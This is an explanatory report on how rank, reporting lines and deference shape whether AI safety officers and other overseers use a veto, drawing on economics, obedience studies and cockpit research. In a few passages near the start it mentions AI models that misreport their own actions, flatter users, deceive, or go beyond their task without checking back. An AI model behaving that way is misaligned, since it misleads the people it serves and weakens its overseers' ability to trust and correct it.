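# How rank and reporting lines affect whether AI safety overseers use their veto

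## What is an AI overseer's veto, and where do overseers sit?

An AI overseer is a person or body whose job is to check someone else's decisions about an AI system. Some overseers can also stop a decision, and this power is called a veto. AI companies have safety officers who examine models before release, hospitals and employers assign staff to supervise the systems they use, and armed forces have officers and lawyers who review the use of weapons. Many of these overseers rank below the person whose decision they check, so they may not use their veto, or a superior may proceed despite it.

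A safety officer at an AI company might have a week to review a new model. The test scores are good, but the model gave a false account of its own actions in two long sessions, and the officer doubts that it should be released on the planned date. The vice-president who chose that date also writes the officer's annual review. The officer can block the release, send a note of concern, or approve it.

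That officer is invented, but OpenAI faced a similar choice in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some in-house expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update, which flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began a full rollback four days after the rollout had started, and later described the launch as "the wrong call". The testers were model designers, not safety officers, and OpenAI did not name the person who decided, so the episode is not evidence about the effect of rank. Still, OpenAI had to weigh a doubt based on judgement against favourable test results, which is a typical choice.

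By contrast, in September 2026 the same company shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned October release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly attributed the decision to the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. This does not show that the head of safety had the power to stop the release, because the company could have made the same announcement if its chief executive had made the decision on the safety chief's advice.

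### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) gave this distinction its standard form. Formal authority is the right to decide, which a rule or contract gives to a role. Real authority is effective control over what happens. In their model, a subordinate studies possible projects and recommends one to a superior, who can always overrule the recommendation. If the superior has also studied the projects, she picks the one she prefers. If she has learned nothing about them and her aims are close enough to the subordinate's, she approves the recommendation because she might choose something worse herself. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

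The model concerns projects, not vetoes, but it applies fairly well to overseers. A safety officer who may only advise can settle the matter in practice if the executives know little about the hazard and believe that the officer wants roughly what they want. An officer with a binding veto who depends on the product team for every test result is in the position of the uninformed superior, and will tend to approve. A fixed release date makes this worse because it leaves the officer no time to investigate, and Aghion and Tirole list such urgency among the factors that move real authority to the subordinate. They also show that when aims differ enough, subordinates can withhold information from a superior with formal authority because they fear how the superior will use it. A veto may therefore make staff less candid with the overseer, who needs their information to use it well.

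An overseer's formal authority varies in strength. The decision-maker is the person whose decision the overseer checks (a commander, captain or executive). An advisory overseer may object but cannot bind the decision-maker. A veto is a power to stop a decision. The decision-maker must respect it unless a higher authority uses a stated override, which is a decision to proceed regardless. Under a consent requirement, nothing proceeds until the overseer agrees.

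| Form of role | The overseer objects | The overseer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory role | The decision-maker may proceed | The decision goes ahead |
| Veto | The decision stops, unless a higher authority overrides | The decision goes ahead |
| Consent requirement | The decision stops, unless the rule allows an override | The decision stops |

The last column matters most for a junior overseer. A safety officer with a veto has to act against the vice-president, whereas a consent requirement makes the vice-president ask the officer for approval. An officer who is merely uneasy can then delay without accusing anyone, but may also start signing out of habit if approval is needed every week.

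A veto is only advice if the decision-maker or the decision-maker's allies can override it, so overrides deserve as much attention as vetoes. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, urged OpenAI to stop letting its leadership override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

### Three kinds of AI overseer

The first kind of overseer supervises a system already in use, a role that European Union law requires for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report and a hospital compliance officer who, based on patient reports, orders that a model be retrained.

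The second kind of overseer is a safety officer or board committee inside an AI company that judges whether a model is fit for release or wider internal use. The officer usually ranks below the chief executive, while a board committee ranks above, at least formally.

The third is the officer or lawyer in a military chain of command who checks a commander's use of an AI-enabled weapon or targeting tool.

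These overseers check different things. The radiologist corrects a machine, and comes into conflict with a superior only when the correction has a downside, for instance when switching off a faulty tool would slow down the whole department. The safety officer and the military lawyer are checking a person from the start.

### What "rank" is made of

To say that an overseer is "too junior" can mean at least four things.

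An overseer's grade is their level in the organisation's hierarchy, such as major or colonel in an army, or manager or vice-president in a company. Even armies, which have explicit hierarchies, distinguish grade from precedence. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 101. Definitions* defines a grade as a step in a graduated scale that law or regulation establishes, and rank as "the order of precedence among members of the armed forces", so one colonel may outrank another.

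The reporting line is the path by which the overseer receives direction and delivers findings. The rating chain consists of the superiors who evaluate the overseer and so influence promotion and pay. In many jobs one boss fills both roles, but different people can fill them. A safety officer might deliver findings to a board committee every quarter while the chief executive sets the officer's bonus. Tenure protection, a rule that limits who may dismiss or penalise an overseer and on what grounds, constrains the rating chain but does not change the reporting line.

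Perceived expertise is how much the decision-maker thinks the overseer knows, so an overseer can be right and still seem unqualified. The decision-maker may give more weight to a junior researcher who built the test that a model has just failed than to a director who didn't build it.

American prosecutors already consider rank and reporting lines separately when they assess a company's compliance department, the staff who check that the firm obeys the law. The US Justice Department's 2023 questions, reproduced in Compliance Podcast Network's *The Compliance Function in an Organization*, cover whom the compliance department reports to separately from how its stature, pay and title compare with those of other parts of the company. JD Supra's *31 Days to a More Effective Compliance Program* also lists authority and independence, pay and promotion, reporting structure, and staff experience as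 separate factors.

Separating these components is useful because each calls for a different remedy, and a remedy for one may harm another. Moving compliance out of the legal department gives its head an independent reporting line. Yet *The Chief Compliance Officer*, which draws on interviews with 70 general counsels and compliance chiefs, suggests that the move might disempower the compliance chief and make it harder to collaborate with other departments. This is only a hypothesis, but it is plausible because an officer who gains formal authority through a direct line to the board may no longer hear what the lawyers hear.

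Much research does not separate the effects of rank, status and perceived expertise. It often measures the authority gradient, which combines the differences in all three between two people who work together. A captain usually has a higher grade, more flying hours and final command, so a finding that first officers hesitate to challenge captains does not by itself show which of these causes the hesitation.

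### The five steps a veto must pass

Suppose that a planned release really is dangerous. For the overseer's veto to prevent the harm, five things have to happen:

1. The overseer notices the problem.
2. The overseer judges it serious enough to justify a stop.
3. The overseer objects. Researchers call this safety voice: raising a concern about a hazard with someone of equal or higher rank.
4. The decision-maker heeds the objection. The matching term is safety listening, which covers every response from acting on a concern to ignoring it.
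5. The stop survives when the decision-maker, or someone else who wants the release, appeals to a higher authority.

Research on human oversight of AI describes the early steps in some detail. Gaube and colleagues describe a loop in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Their preconditions for intervening include authority and willingness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) names four conditions for an effective overseer: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own conduct (which an exhausted or drunk overseer lacks), and the motivation to do the job well. An overseer could meet all four conditions and still fail at the fourth or fifth step, where the outcome depends on other people.

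The number of steps matters because losses compound. If each of the five steps has a 0.9 chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. These figures are illustrative, but they show how an arrangement with no obviously weak step can miss about four dangerous releases in ten. If the chance at each step is 0.8, the result falls to about 0.33. It falls to the same level if four steps stay at 0.9 and one, such as the willingness to object to one's own boss, drops to 0.5.

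The steps are not really independent. Multiplying the figures is still correct if each one is the chance of passing that step given success at the earlier ones. The natural mistake is to improve one figure and assume the others will stay the same.

Aghion and Tirole's model gives a reason to expect the later steps to affect the first. The subordinate learns the facts with probability *e*, which rises with his effort, and the superior learns them with probability *E*. The subordinate gains *b* if his own preferred project goes ahead, and on average only a fraction β of that if the superior's does. When the superior can overrule him, his expected gain, before subtracting his effort, is *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb*. His findings count only when the superior has none, so a small increase in *e* raises his expected gain by (1 − *E*)*b* per unit. When nobody can overrule him, his expected gain is *eb*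 + (1 − *e*)*Eβb*, which rises by (1 − *Eβ*)*b* per unit of *e*. With *E* at 0.8 and β at 0.5, these increases are 0.2*b* and 0.6*b*, so the reward for looking is three times as large when he can't be overruled, if the superior's own effort stays the same. An overseer who expects to lose at step four or five therefore has less reason to look hard at step one.

Dependence also makes an overseer's acceptance rate misleading. Suppose two overseers each face 100 dangerous releases. The first objects only when the case is overwhelming, which happens 10 times, and executives accept 9 of those objections. The second objects 60 times, and executives accept 36. The first has the higher acceptance rate, at 90 per cent compared with 60 per cent, but the second has prevented four times as many dangerous releases. The rate at which a company's executives accept safety objections is therefore weak evidence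 of whether its overseers are effective, because timid overseers can have a high rate by objecting only in the clearest cases.

These calculations leave out false alarms. An overseer who stopped everything would pass all five steps every time and be useless, and a superior who seems to ignore an objection at step four is sometimes correctly rejecting a bad one.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows how hard it can be to say which step failed. Some testers noticed something, but according to OpenAI they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. This was a partial failure at the second step. The decision-makers then gave the testers' impressions less weight than the user data, which was a failure at the fourth. The formal rules contributed to both failures. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious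 users, and its tests for problems such as deception were used more to track progress than to block launches. OpenAI later said it would treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the user tests look good.

### Why flight crews, military lawyers and compliance officers

AI companies seldom publish their internal disputes, so much of the evidence about rank and vetoes has to come from older professions. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, has argued that AI must imitate the layered safeguards of two older industries, aviation and nuclear power, as Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reported.

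Researchers can observe the middle steps most closely in flight crews. Two pilots of different rank share the same instruments, one has a duty to monitor the other, and cockpit recordings and simulators let researchers hear who spoke up and what the captain did next. Because a crash endangers both pilots, a conflict over whether safety matters is unlikely to explain why a first officer stays silent or a captain doesn't listen. The authority gradient between them is a better explanation.

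The aims of military lawyers and commanders diverge further. The commander wants to complete a mission, and the lawyer advises on whether the law permits it. Both serve in the same hierarchy, with the lawyer usually at a lower grade. Because the lawyer's role is mainly advisory, it is useful for studying how much real authority an adviser can have without a veto. It is also the closest match to the third kind of AI overseer, and sometimes the same person holds both roles.

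Bank risk and compliance officers are the closest parallel to the safety officer in an AI company. They are paid by the firm they are supposed to restrain, and they question decisions that make money for colleagues who often outrank them. Their rank, pay and reporting lines vary between banks and over time, so researchers can study whether banks with stronger overseers take fewer bad risks.

All three professions have an advantage over AI oversight at the second step. A pilot who sees the ground approaching knows the danger, and a bank has long records of loans that failed. But an AI safety officer who objects to a new model may have to persuade a superior that a hazard is serious when nobody has yet seen it cause harm.

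## Why would someone entitled to stop a decision let it pass?

An overseer who suspects danger may stay silent because they think the consequences of a veto would be too severe, or because they think their superior probably knows better. Economists have mostly studied the first explanation and psychologists the second. An outsider can easily confuse the two, since the overseer is silent either way, but they call for different remedies. Job protection, for example, does little for an overseer who no longer trusts their own judgement.

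### What a stop costs the overseer

A short calculation captures the economic explanation. It needs five quantities:

- *p* is the overseer's probability that the action is harmful.
- *B* is the value the overseer puts on preventing that harm.
- *q* is the chance that the stop holds.
- *K* is the personal cost of stopping, such as a bad evaluation or a soured relationship with the boss.
- *F* is the cost of a needless stop.

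A stop does good only if the action is harmful and the stop holds, so its expected benefit is *pqB*. The overseer pays *K* in every case, and *F* as well if the action was harmless. It is therefore worth stopping when

*pqB* > *K* + (1 − *p*)*F*

which rearranges to

*p* > *p\** = (*K* + *F*) / (*qB* + *F*)

The threshold *p\** is how confident the overseer must be for a stop to be worthwhile. The table sets *B* at 100 and *F* at 10 throughout. All the numbers are illustrative.

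| Overseer | *K* | *q* | Threshold *p\** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 5 | 0.9 | 15% |
| Senior, but with the junior's personal cost | 30 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Senior, but with the junior's chance of holding | 5 | 0.4 | 30% |
| Junior | 30 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Junior whose stops rarely hold | 30 | 0.25 | 114% |

The senior and the junior care equally about the harm and about false alarms, yet the junior needs to be more than five times as confident before using the veto. The junior has more to lose personally, which multiplies the threshold by about 2.7, and the junior's veto is less likely to hold, which doubles it. Removing either difference would lower the junior's threshold considerably but still leave it at least twice the senior's.

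In the last row the threshold is above 100 per cent, so this overseer would let the action pass even when certain that it was harmful. Better tests would therefore not change the decision. This happens whenever *K* is greater than *qB*.

The formula leaves out the blame an overseer may face for staying silent. Suppose that an overseer who said nothing about a real harm would later take blame worth 50 on the same scale, and that objecting removes this blame even if a superior overrides the veto. The junior's threshold then falls from 80 to 40 per cent. But a cautious memo might protect the overseer from blame just as well as a veto, with milder personal consequences, so fear of blame may produce more memos than vetoes.

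### Why the chance of holding is hard to judge

Aghion and Tirole's model, in which an informed superior can overrule a subordinate, is mainly about *q*. The subordinate earns a constant wage and isn't punished for an unwelcome recommendation, so the only risk in making one is that it will be overruled.

They also sketch the case of a superior who deals with many subordinates over time. To preserve the subordinates' initiative, she may build a reputation for intervening only in matters important to her. An overseer who works for such a superior will win disputes only when little is at stake for her. A safety officer who has won twenty requests for extra tests could easily overestimate the chance of stopping a major release.

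In another variant in their paper, the superior loses something by reversing a decision, so she does it only when she has more at stake than she would lose. The same reasoning suggests that if a company's chief executive had to defend every override before the board, more stops would hold when a release was moderately valuable to the company, but the rule would protect the overseer least when the release was most valuable.

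### Reporting what the boss already believes

An overseer can also let a decision pass by softening the report on which it rests. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed why workers might do this when their firm evaluates them subjectively. In the basic model, as described in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men*, a boss wants to know some number. An employee can estimate it, and does so more accurately by working harder. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to her estimate. This encourages hard work, because a careful estimate tends to be close to hers, but it also encourages the employee to find out what she thinks and report something similar.

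The problem arises because the boss has no other standard for grading the work, so it can occur even if this employee is neither timid nor expecting punishment for disagreeing. A weather forecaster's boss can check a forecast against the weather, but a safety officer's boss may have no comparable way to check a warning.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. But Ewerhart and Schmitz showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. If they are right, conformity comes from a flaw in how a firm evaluates its staff, which the firm could fix.

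Overcoming Bias objects that in Prendergast's model a sensible boss would hide her opinion until the employee had reported, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that these bosses' own superiors judge them partly by whether their staff agree with them. Once a vice-president has announced a release date, the safety officer knows which answer the vice-president wants.

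### When dissent is worth its cost

If overseers whose aims differ from the decision-maker's cause friction, a firm might prefer to appoint people who agree with her. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a decision-maker who selects projects and an implementer who carries them out. In the model, some divergence between their preferences pushes the decision-maker to use objective information and makes her choices more credible, but it also makes the implementer less motivated to carry out projects he wouldn't have chosen.

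*Financial Risk Management*, by the same three economists, applies the idea to banks. A trader chooses between two assets with the same average payoff, one of them riskier. A public signal indicates which asset is more likely to succeed. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, so she leans towards the risky asset even when the signal favours the safe one. A risk manager must approve the purchase, which makes this a consent requirement.

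Suppose the signal is right 70 per cent of the time, and the risk manager's chance of approving an asset rises in proportion to what he expects to gain from it. With no risk manager, the trader follows a signal for the safe asset only if success with the risky asset would pay her less than 2.3 times as much as success with the safe one. If there is a risk manager who earns the same from any successful asset, she follows the signal up to 5.4 times as much, because she expects him to refuse the worse choice more often. He changes her behaviour before he has refused anything, so oversight can be effective even with few refusals.

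If the risk manager's own reward is as skewed towards the risky asset as the trader's, the limit drops back to 2.3, where it stood without him. He still has full formal authority, but he lets the risky asset through because he wants it to succeed. A safety officer whose bonus depends on a successful launch could be in a similar position.

Weak evidence also makes the check less effective. If the signal is right 55 per cent of the time, a risk manager with even-handed pay raises the limit only from 1.2 to 1.5. An overseer of a poorly understood hazard has the same difficulty, because neither side can be sure which choice the evidence supports.

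Landier and his co-authors add that a trader can win a risk manager's approval with favours, such as a lucrative job on the trading side. A risk manager who hopes for such a job then has a reason not to block her deal. The more her potential gain exceeds his, the more easily she can compensate him for letting the deal through.

### Doubting one's own judgement

In all these models the overseer is confident in the evidence and calculates what to do with it. Psychologists and sociologists have asked whether rank changes what the overseer believes. According to status characteristics theory, which Joseph Berger and colleagues developed in the 1970s, people who notice a difference in status judge the higher-status person to be more competent, even at tasks unrelated to the source of the status.

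Psych Safety's *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* describes how Milanovich and colleagues applied the theory to cockpits in 1998. They gave student aviators biographies of two colleagues that were identical except for the label, pilot or copilot. The students rated the pilot higher on competence, intelligence, leadership and verbal ability, and expected the pilot to be a better teacher. But these were students judging people on paper, so the experiment does not show how large the effect is in a working cockpit. It also did not test whether people set aside their own view in favor of someone they rate higher, which is what matters for overseers.

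Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested that more directly. They told each of 78 male students at a US Navy technical school that he had a partner, whom he saw only on video. Some students were paired with Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and others with Seaman Webster, whom they outranked. Each student looked at 25 slides, each with two checkerboard patterns, and chose the pattern with more white. He then saw his partner's choice and made a final decision. The researchers had picked slides with no clear answer and staged most of the disagreements.

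When the partner disagreed, students kept their own answer 73 per cent of the time against the seaman but only 57 per cent against the lieutenant. Half the students worked under the threat of tear gas, which the researchers never released. These students kept their answer 60 per cent of the time against the seaman and 41 per cent against the lieutenant. Stress made students give way more often to both ranks, but the gap between the ranks stayed about the same.

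The experimenters described no penalty for disagreeing, and the students rated the lieutenant as more capable, so deference is a better explanation than fear. Still, sailors who have learned to obey lieutenants may also do so in a laboratory out of habit. The slides also gave the students little reason to stick to their own judgment. An overseer who is merely uneasy about a model is closer to their position than one with a failed test result, who has definite evidence to cite.

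Status also matters in groups that have worked together for longer. *Status Processes in Permanent Work Groups* studied 2,077 members of 224 research and development teams in 30 corporations and found that status in the team, in the company and in wider society all affected how members interacted.

In the formula, deference lowers *p*. Suppose a safety officer reads the test results and puts the chance of harm at 90 per cent, while the vice-president puts it at 10. If the officer gives both views equal weight, her estimate falls to 50 per cent. The junior overseer in the table, who needs 80 per cent to use the veto, would have stopped the release before hearing the vice-president's opinion but lets it pass afterwards.

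An overseer should give more weight to a superior's view when the superior has seen more evidence. But status characteristics theory describes the error of treating rank as evidence of knowledge when it isn't.

### Obeying an authority: Milgram and Hofling

The psychologist Stanley Milgram studied a stronger kind of deference, in which people carry out an order that seems to hurt someone. He told participants to give another person an electric shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The shocks were fake. In his best-known result, 65 per cent of participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts while an experimenter in a lab coat urged them on.

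Milgram's 1974 book *Obedience to Authority* also describes experiments that varied who gave the orders. In one, the experimenter left the room, and an accomplice posing as an ordinary participant proposed raising the shocks. Only 4 of 20 participants went to the maximum. In another, two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue, and none of the 20 participants reached the maximum. The first result suggests that the authority's status matters, although the experimenter was also out of the room. The second suggests that people find it much easier to stop when another authority supports stopping.

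In Milgram's obedience experiments, the experimenter had no control over the participants' careers, so fear for one's job cannot explain their obedience. Milgram argued that obedient people see themselves as agents of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for the result. This differs from believing that the superior knows better, because a person could think an order wrong and still consider the superior responsible for it.

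Later researchers have qualified the findings. Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point, 70 per cent of participants were willing to continue, against 82.5 per cent in Milgram's comparable condition. In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues used Milgram's archives to report that, in 18 of 23 variations, participants who fully believed the shocks were painful gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. Some participants who seemed obedient may therefore have continued because they doubted the shocks were painful.

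Charles Hofling's 1966 study tested whether nurses in a psychiatric hospital would refuse a dangerous order when they had written grounds and a professional duty to do so. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a man calling himself Dr Smith, whom none of the nurses had met, telephoned 22 of them on night duty. He asked each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug whose label stated a daily maximum of 10. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. Hospital rules forbade telephone orders, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, which was a harmless placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them.

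The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. Most of this second group were students, so the comparison can't precisely measure the gap between intentions and behaviour. But it suggests that an organisation learns little by asking its overseers whether they would use their veto.

The nurses gave varied accounts of why they complied, although the study is often cited as proof of blind obedience. About half of those who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. They failed at the first of the five steps, where courage would not have helped. The others noticed but deferred to the doctor's expertise, assuming the dose must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused, so refusing had personal consequences. Hofling did not vary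 the conditions, so we cannot tell from the result how much each reason contributed.

Rank and Jacobson got a very different result in 1977. They telephoned 18 nurses, using the name of a real doctor at the hospital, and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The nurses were free to consult colleagues, and only 2 prepared to give the dose. JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, attributes the drop to the chance to talk to others. That is plausible, but the nurses' knowledge of Valium could explain it just as well, because the researchers changed the caller, the drug and the access to colleagues all at once.

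A 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues falls between the two. An actor playing a senior physician gave an incorrect drug order to 48 paediatric resuscitation teams, and 24 followed it. Simply Psychology considers this the most trustworthy of these medical obedience studies because it used professional teams at several sites. Teams were more likely to comply when the actor behaved more hierarchically. This is only an association, but it suggests that a superior's manner may matter as well as rank.

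Krackow and Blass found in 1995, as JoVE reports, that nurses who refused an order felt more personally responsible than those who complied. This fits Milgram's explanation, although refusing might also have led nurses to remember feeling more responsible than they did at the time.

### How to tell fear from deference

In most workplaces, the superior who seems to know best also controls the overseer's career, so it is hard to tell whether an overseer who lets a decision pass is deferring to expertise or protecting their job. A research review that the Flight Safety Foundation summarised found that first officers tended to doubt themselves and presume that captains were competent, and that some studies also cited career pressure. To separate the two motives, researchers need situations where each would lead to different behaviour.

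| Situation | If the overseer fears the consequences | If the overseer defers |
|---|---|---|
| The superior loses control over the overseer's pay and promotion | More stops | Little change |
| The superior has high status but no power over the overseer | As many stops as with an equal | Fewer stops than with an equal |
| The overseer gives a confidential estimate after hearing the superior's view | The estimate stays high | The estimate moves towards the superior's |
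| The superior's view stays hidden until the overseer has decided | Little change, if the overseer must still object openly | More stops |

Driskell and Salas's experiment and Milgram's both fit the second row and favour deference. Hofling's study fits none of the rows, because the doctor had both expertise and the power to make a nurse's life difficult.

Prendergast's yes-man would speak up if someone other than his boss graded him, as a fearful overseer would, but also if he didn't know the boss's opinion, as a deferential one would. Asking for his estimate in confidence is the best way to identify him, because he still believes his own figures.

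The first row also needs care, because an overseer can be both fearful and deferential. The officer whose confidence fell from 90 to 50 per cent after hearing the vice-president let the release pass because 50 was below the threshold of 80. If job protection cut the personal cost from 30 to 5, the threshold would fall to 30 per cent, and the officer would stop the release while deferring just as much. An increase in stops after such a reform would therefore show that the consequences mattered, but not that the overseer had been confident all along.

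## Do junior monitors call a stop less often than senior ones?

In most organisations an overseer is always junior, or always senior, to the person they check, so comparing junior overseers with senior ones usually means comparing two different jobs. Airliners are an exception. The captain outranks the first officer, but they normally take turns flying. While one flies, the other monitors the instruments and the flying pilot's actions, and they swap for the next flight. The monitor is therefore the senior pilot on about half of all flights and the junior pilot on the rest, while the cockpit and the duties stay the same.

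The monitoring pilot has a veto. If a landing looks unsafe, either pilot can call a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. Airlines usually require the flying pilot to obey the call, whatever the caller's rank.

Pilots of both ranks have reasons to hesitate. An article in The Conversation reports that about one go-around (abandoned landing) in ten has a hazardous outcome, so a needless stop adds risk. It also cites a 2011 study in which pilots continued 95 per cent of the unstable approaches that they should have abandoned. Stops are therefore rare at any rank, and the question is whether they are even rarer when the monitor is junior.

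### Captains and first officers in a simulator

Behrend and Dehais (2020), in *How role assignment impacts decision-making in high-risk environments*, tested 62 pilots from one airline, 32 captains and 30 first officers. Half flew and half monitored, with almost equal numbers of each rank in both roles. Each shared a full-flight simulator with a confederate pilot of the opposite rank, whom the researchers had told to behave neutrally and not take the initiative, so a monitoring first officer faced no pressure from the captain beyond the captain's rank.

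During a rainy approach to Munich, air traffic control reported a tailwind within the aircraft's 10-knot landing limit, but from 700 feet above the ground the cockpit display showed one above it. The two readings could both be correct, because controllers measure the wind on the ground while the aircraft computes it at its own height. Company procedures allowed pilots either to continue or to go around, so landing was not necessarily a mistake.

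The table shows how many pilots chose to go around, worked out from the totals and test results in the paper.

| Role | Captains | First officers | Chance of a gap this large if rank made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 11 of 16 (69%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 1.1% |
| Flying | 10 of 16 (63%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 10% |

Monitoring captains called a stop more than three times as often as monitoring first officers, a gap of 49 percentage points. Among flying pilots, the gap between captains and first officers was 29 points and not statistically significant. With only 15 or 16 pilots in each group, these results don't show that rank matters more for monitors. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −26 to +65 points.

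Two explanations therefore remain. First officers may hesitate to stop a captain, or captains may be more cautious about tailwinds whoever is flying. Captains have more experience and bear legal responsibility for the flight, and either could make them more cautious. Across both roles, 66 per cent of captains and 27 per cent of first officers chose to go around. The experiment with identical biographies that Psych Safety describes separated rank from experience, but it was a written exercise.

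The simulator study is more informative about the step at which first officers let the approach pass. Eye-trackers showed that below 200 feet, monitoring pilots directed 23 per cent of their glances at the wind display, compared with 6 per cent for flying pilots. The researchers found that this difference depended on role rather than rank. Pilots with fewer flying hours looked at the display slightly more often than experienced ones. The monitoring first officers therefore probably noticed the problem about as often as the captains did, although people can look at a number without taking it in. The two groups more likely differed in how serious they thought the problem was, or in how willing they were to call a stop.

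Monitoring pilots of both ranks also took longer to decide, averaging 9.2 seconds after passing 200 feet, compared with 6.4 seconds for flying pilots. In videos, most monitoring pilots read out the wind speed and direction before calling a go-around, possibly hoping that the flying pilot would act on the figures.

Pilots said it was easier to decide when the crew had agreed on a limit in advance. One flying pilot had asked the monitor to report any tailwind above 13 knots, and said they would then go around. A first officer with such an agreement only has to report a number, which is easier than questioning the captain's judgement. Behrend and Dehais recommend briefing these limits in advance but did not test whether doing so leads first officers to call more stops.

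### Deciding beside a risk-taking captain

In the simulator study, even the first officers who were flying had a captain beside them, so it can't show how they would have decided alone. *Hierarchy in the cockpit* (Fabre et al., 2022) compared the same junior pilots with and without a senior colleague. According to Psych Safety's *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, the participants were 17 male student pilots who had almost finished their training. They decided whether to land or go around in 50 situations that ranged from safe to extremely risky.

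They then met a uniformed Air France captain who flew the A380, a large airliner. An earlier conference abstract, *Hierarchical Pressure In The Cockpit* (2020), adds that the experimenter described him as a great pilot with long experience. The captain told an invented story about landing successfully in bad conditions and left the room. The students judged the same landings again, this time as his first officers. For each landing, they made a private choice, learned what the captain had chosen, and made a final choice that he would see. The captain's choices were scripted, and he chose to land in all but the extremely risky situations.

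The students chose to land more often once they had the captain as a partner, by 19 per cent in moderately risky situations and 15 per cent in highly risky ones.

In the moderately risky situations, the increase appeared before the students knew the captain's choice. The researchers think the students wanted to impress him, but he would not see their private choices. His story may instead have persuaded them that such landings were safer than they had thought. If so, they were deferring to him, and hiding a superior's view would protect an overseer's judgement only if the superior had not already hinted at it.

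In the highly risky situations, the students changed their choices only after learning that the captain wanted to land. Those who saw him as more authoritative changed more, while their trust in him made no detectable difference. Fear of opposing him would explain this better than respect for his judgement would, but 17 students are too few to rule out a link with trust.

A more basic weakness of the experiment is that every student decided first alone and then with the captain, and none had a partner of equal rank. Practice, or having any partner at all, could explain part of the increase. The students were also acting as flying pilots, so the experiment shows that a senior colleague may change a junior's judgement, but not whether a junior monitor would stop the senior colleague.

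The captain's influence also made some decisions safer. When deciding alone, the students chose to land in 30 per cent of the extremely risky situations, but they insisted on landing in only 8 per cent after learning that the captain wanted to go around. Juniors do better by deferring when their superior is right, so the harm from deference depends on how often the superior is wrong.

### Accidents with the captain flying

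If junior monitors stop fewer mistakes, accidents should be more common when the captain flies and the first officer monitors. Becker and Ayton (2024) tested this in *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents*, using reports of 2,293 accidents and incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2020. Of the 841 cases where they could establish who was flying, the captain was flying in 597 (71 per cent) and the first officer in 244 (29 per cent). Among hull losses, which are accidents that destroy an aircraft or damage it beyond repair, the captain was flying in 163 (80 per cent) and the first officer in 41 (20 per cent).

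Earlier researchers had found the same pattern. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, covered 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain was flying in 30 of them. In 1999, Jentsch and colleagues examined 221 reports of US airline incidents and found that the captain was flying in 142, or 64 per cent. However, a 2012 review of 50 major US accidents found no such association, and in a 1982 study of 245 incidents, some types were more common when the first officer was flying.

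All these splits depend on how often each pilot flies. If captains flew 71 per cent of the time, they would be flying in 71 per cent of events even if the roles made no difference. Becker and Ayton assumed an even split because crews normally alternate. They tested this assumption on collisions with birds and other wildlife, which should happen equally often whoever is flying. In the 30 cases where they could identify the flying pilot, the first officer was flying in 16 and the captain in 14.

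This supports the assumption, but 30 cases give only a rough estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the captain's share of flights runs from about 28 to 66 per cent. For different values of that share, the next table shows the ratio of events per flight with the captain flying to events per flight with the first officer flying. A ratio of 1.0 means no difference.

| Captain's share of flights | All 841 events | Hull losses | All events, with takeovers reassigned |
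|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (the bird-strike estimate) | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 58% | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 66% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 71% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

A share of 71 per cent is unlikely given the bird-strike data, so on this evidence the effect doesn't vanish, though it could be much smaller than it looks. The hull-loss figure is more robust, because it stays at about 2 even at the top of the interval.

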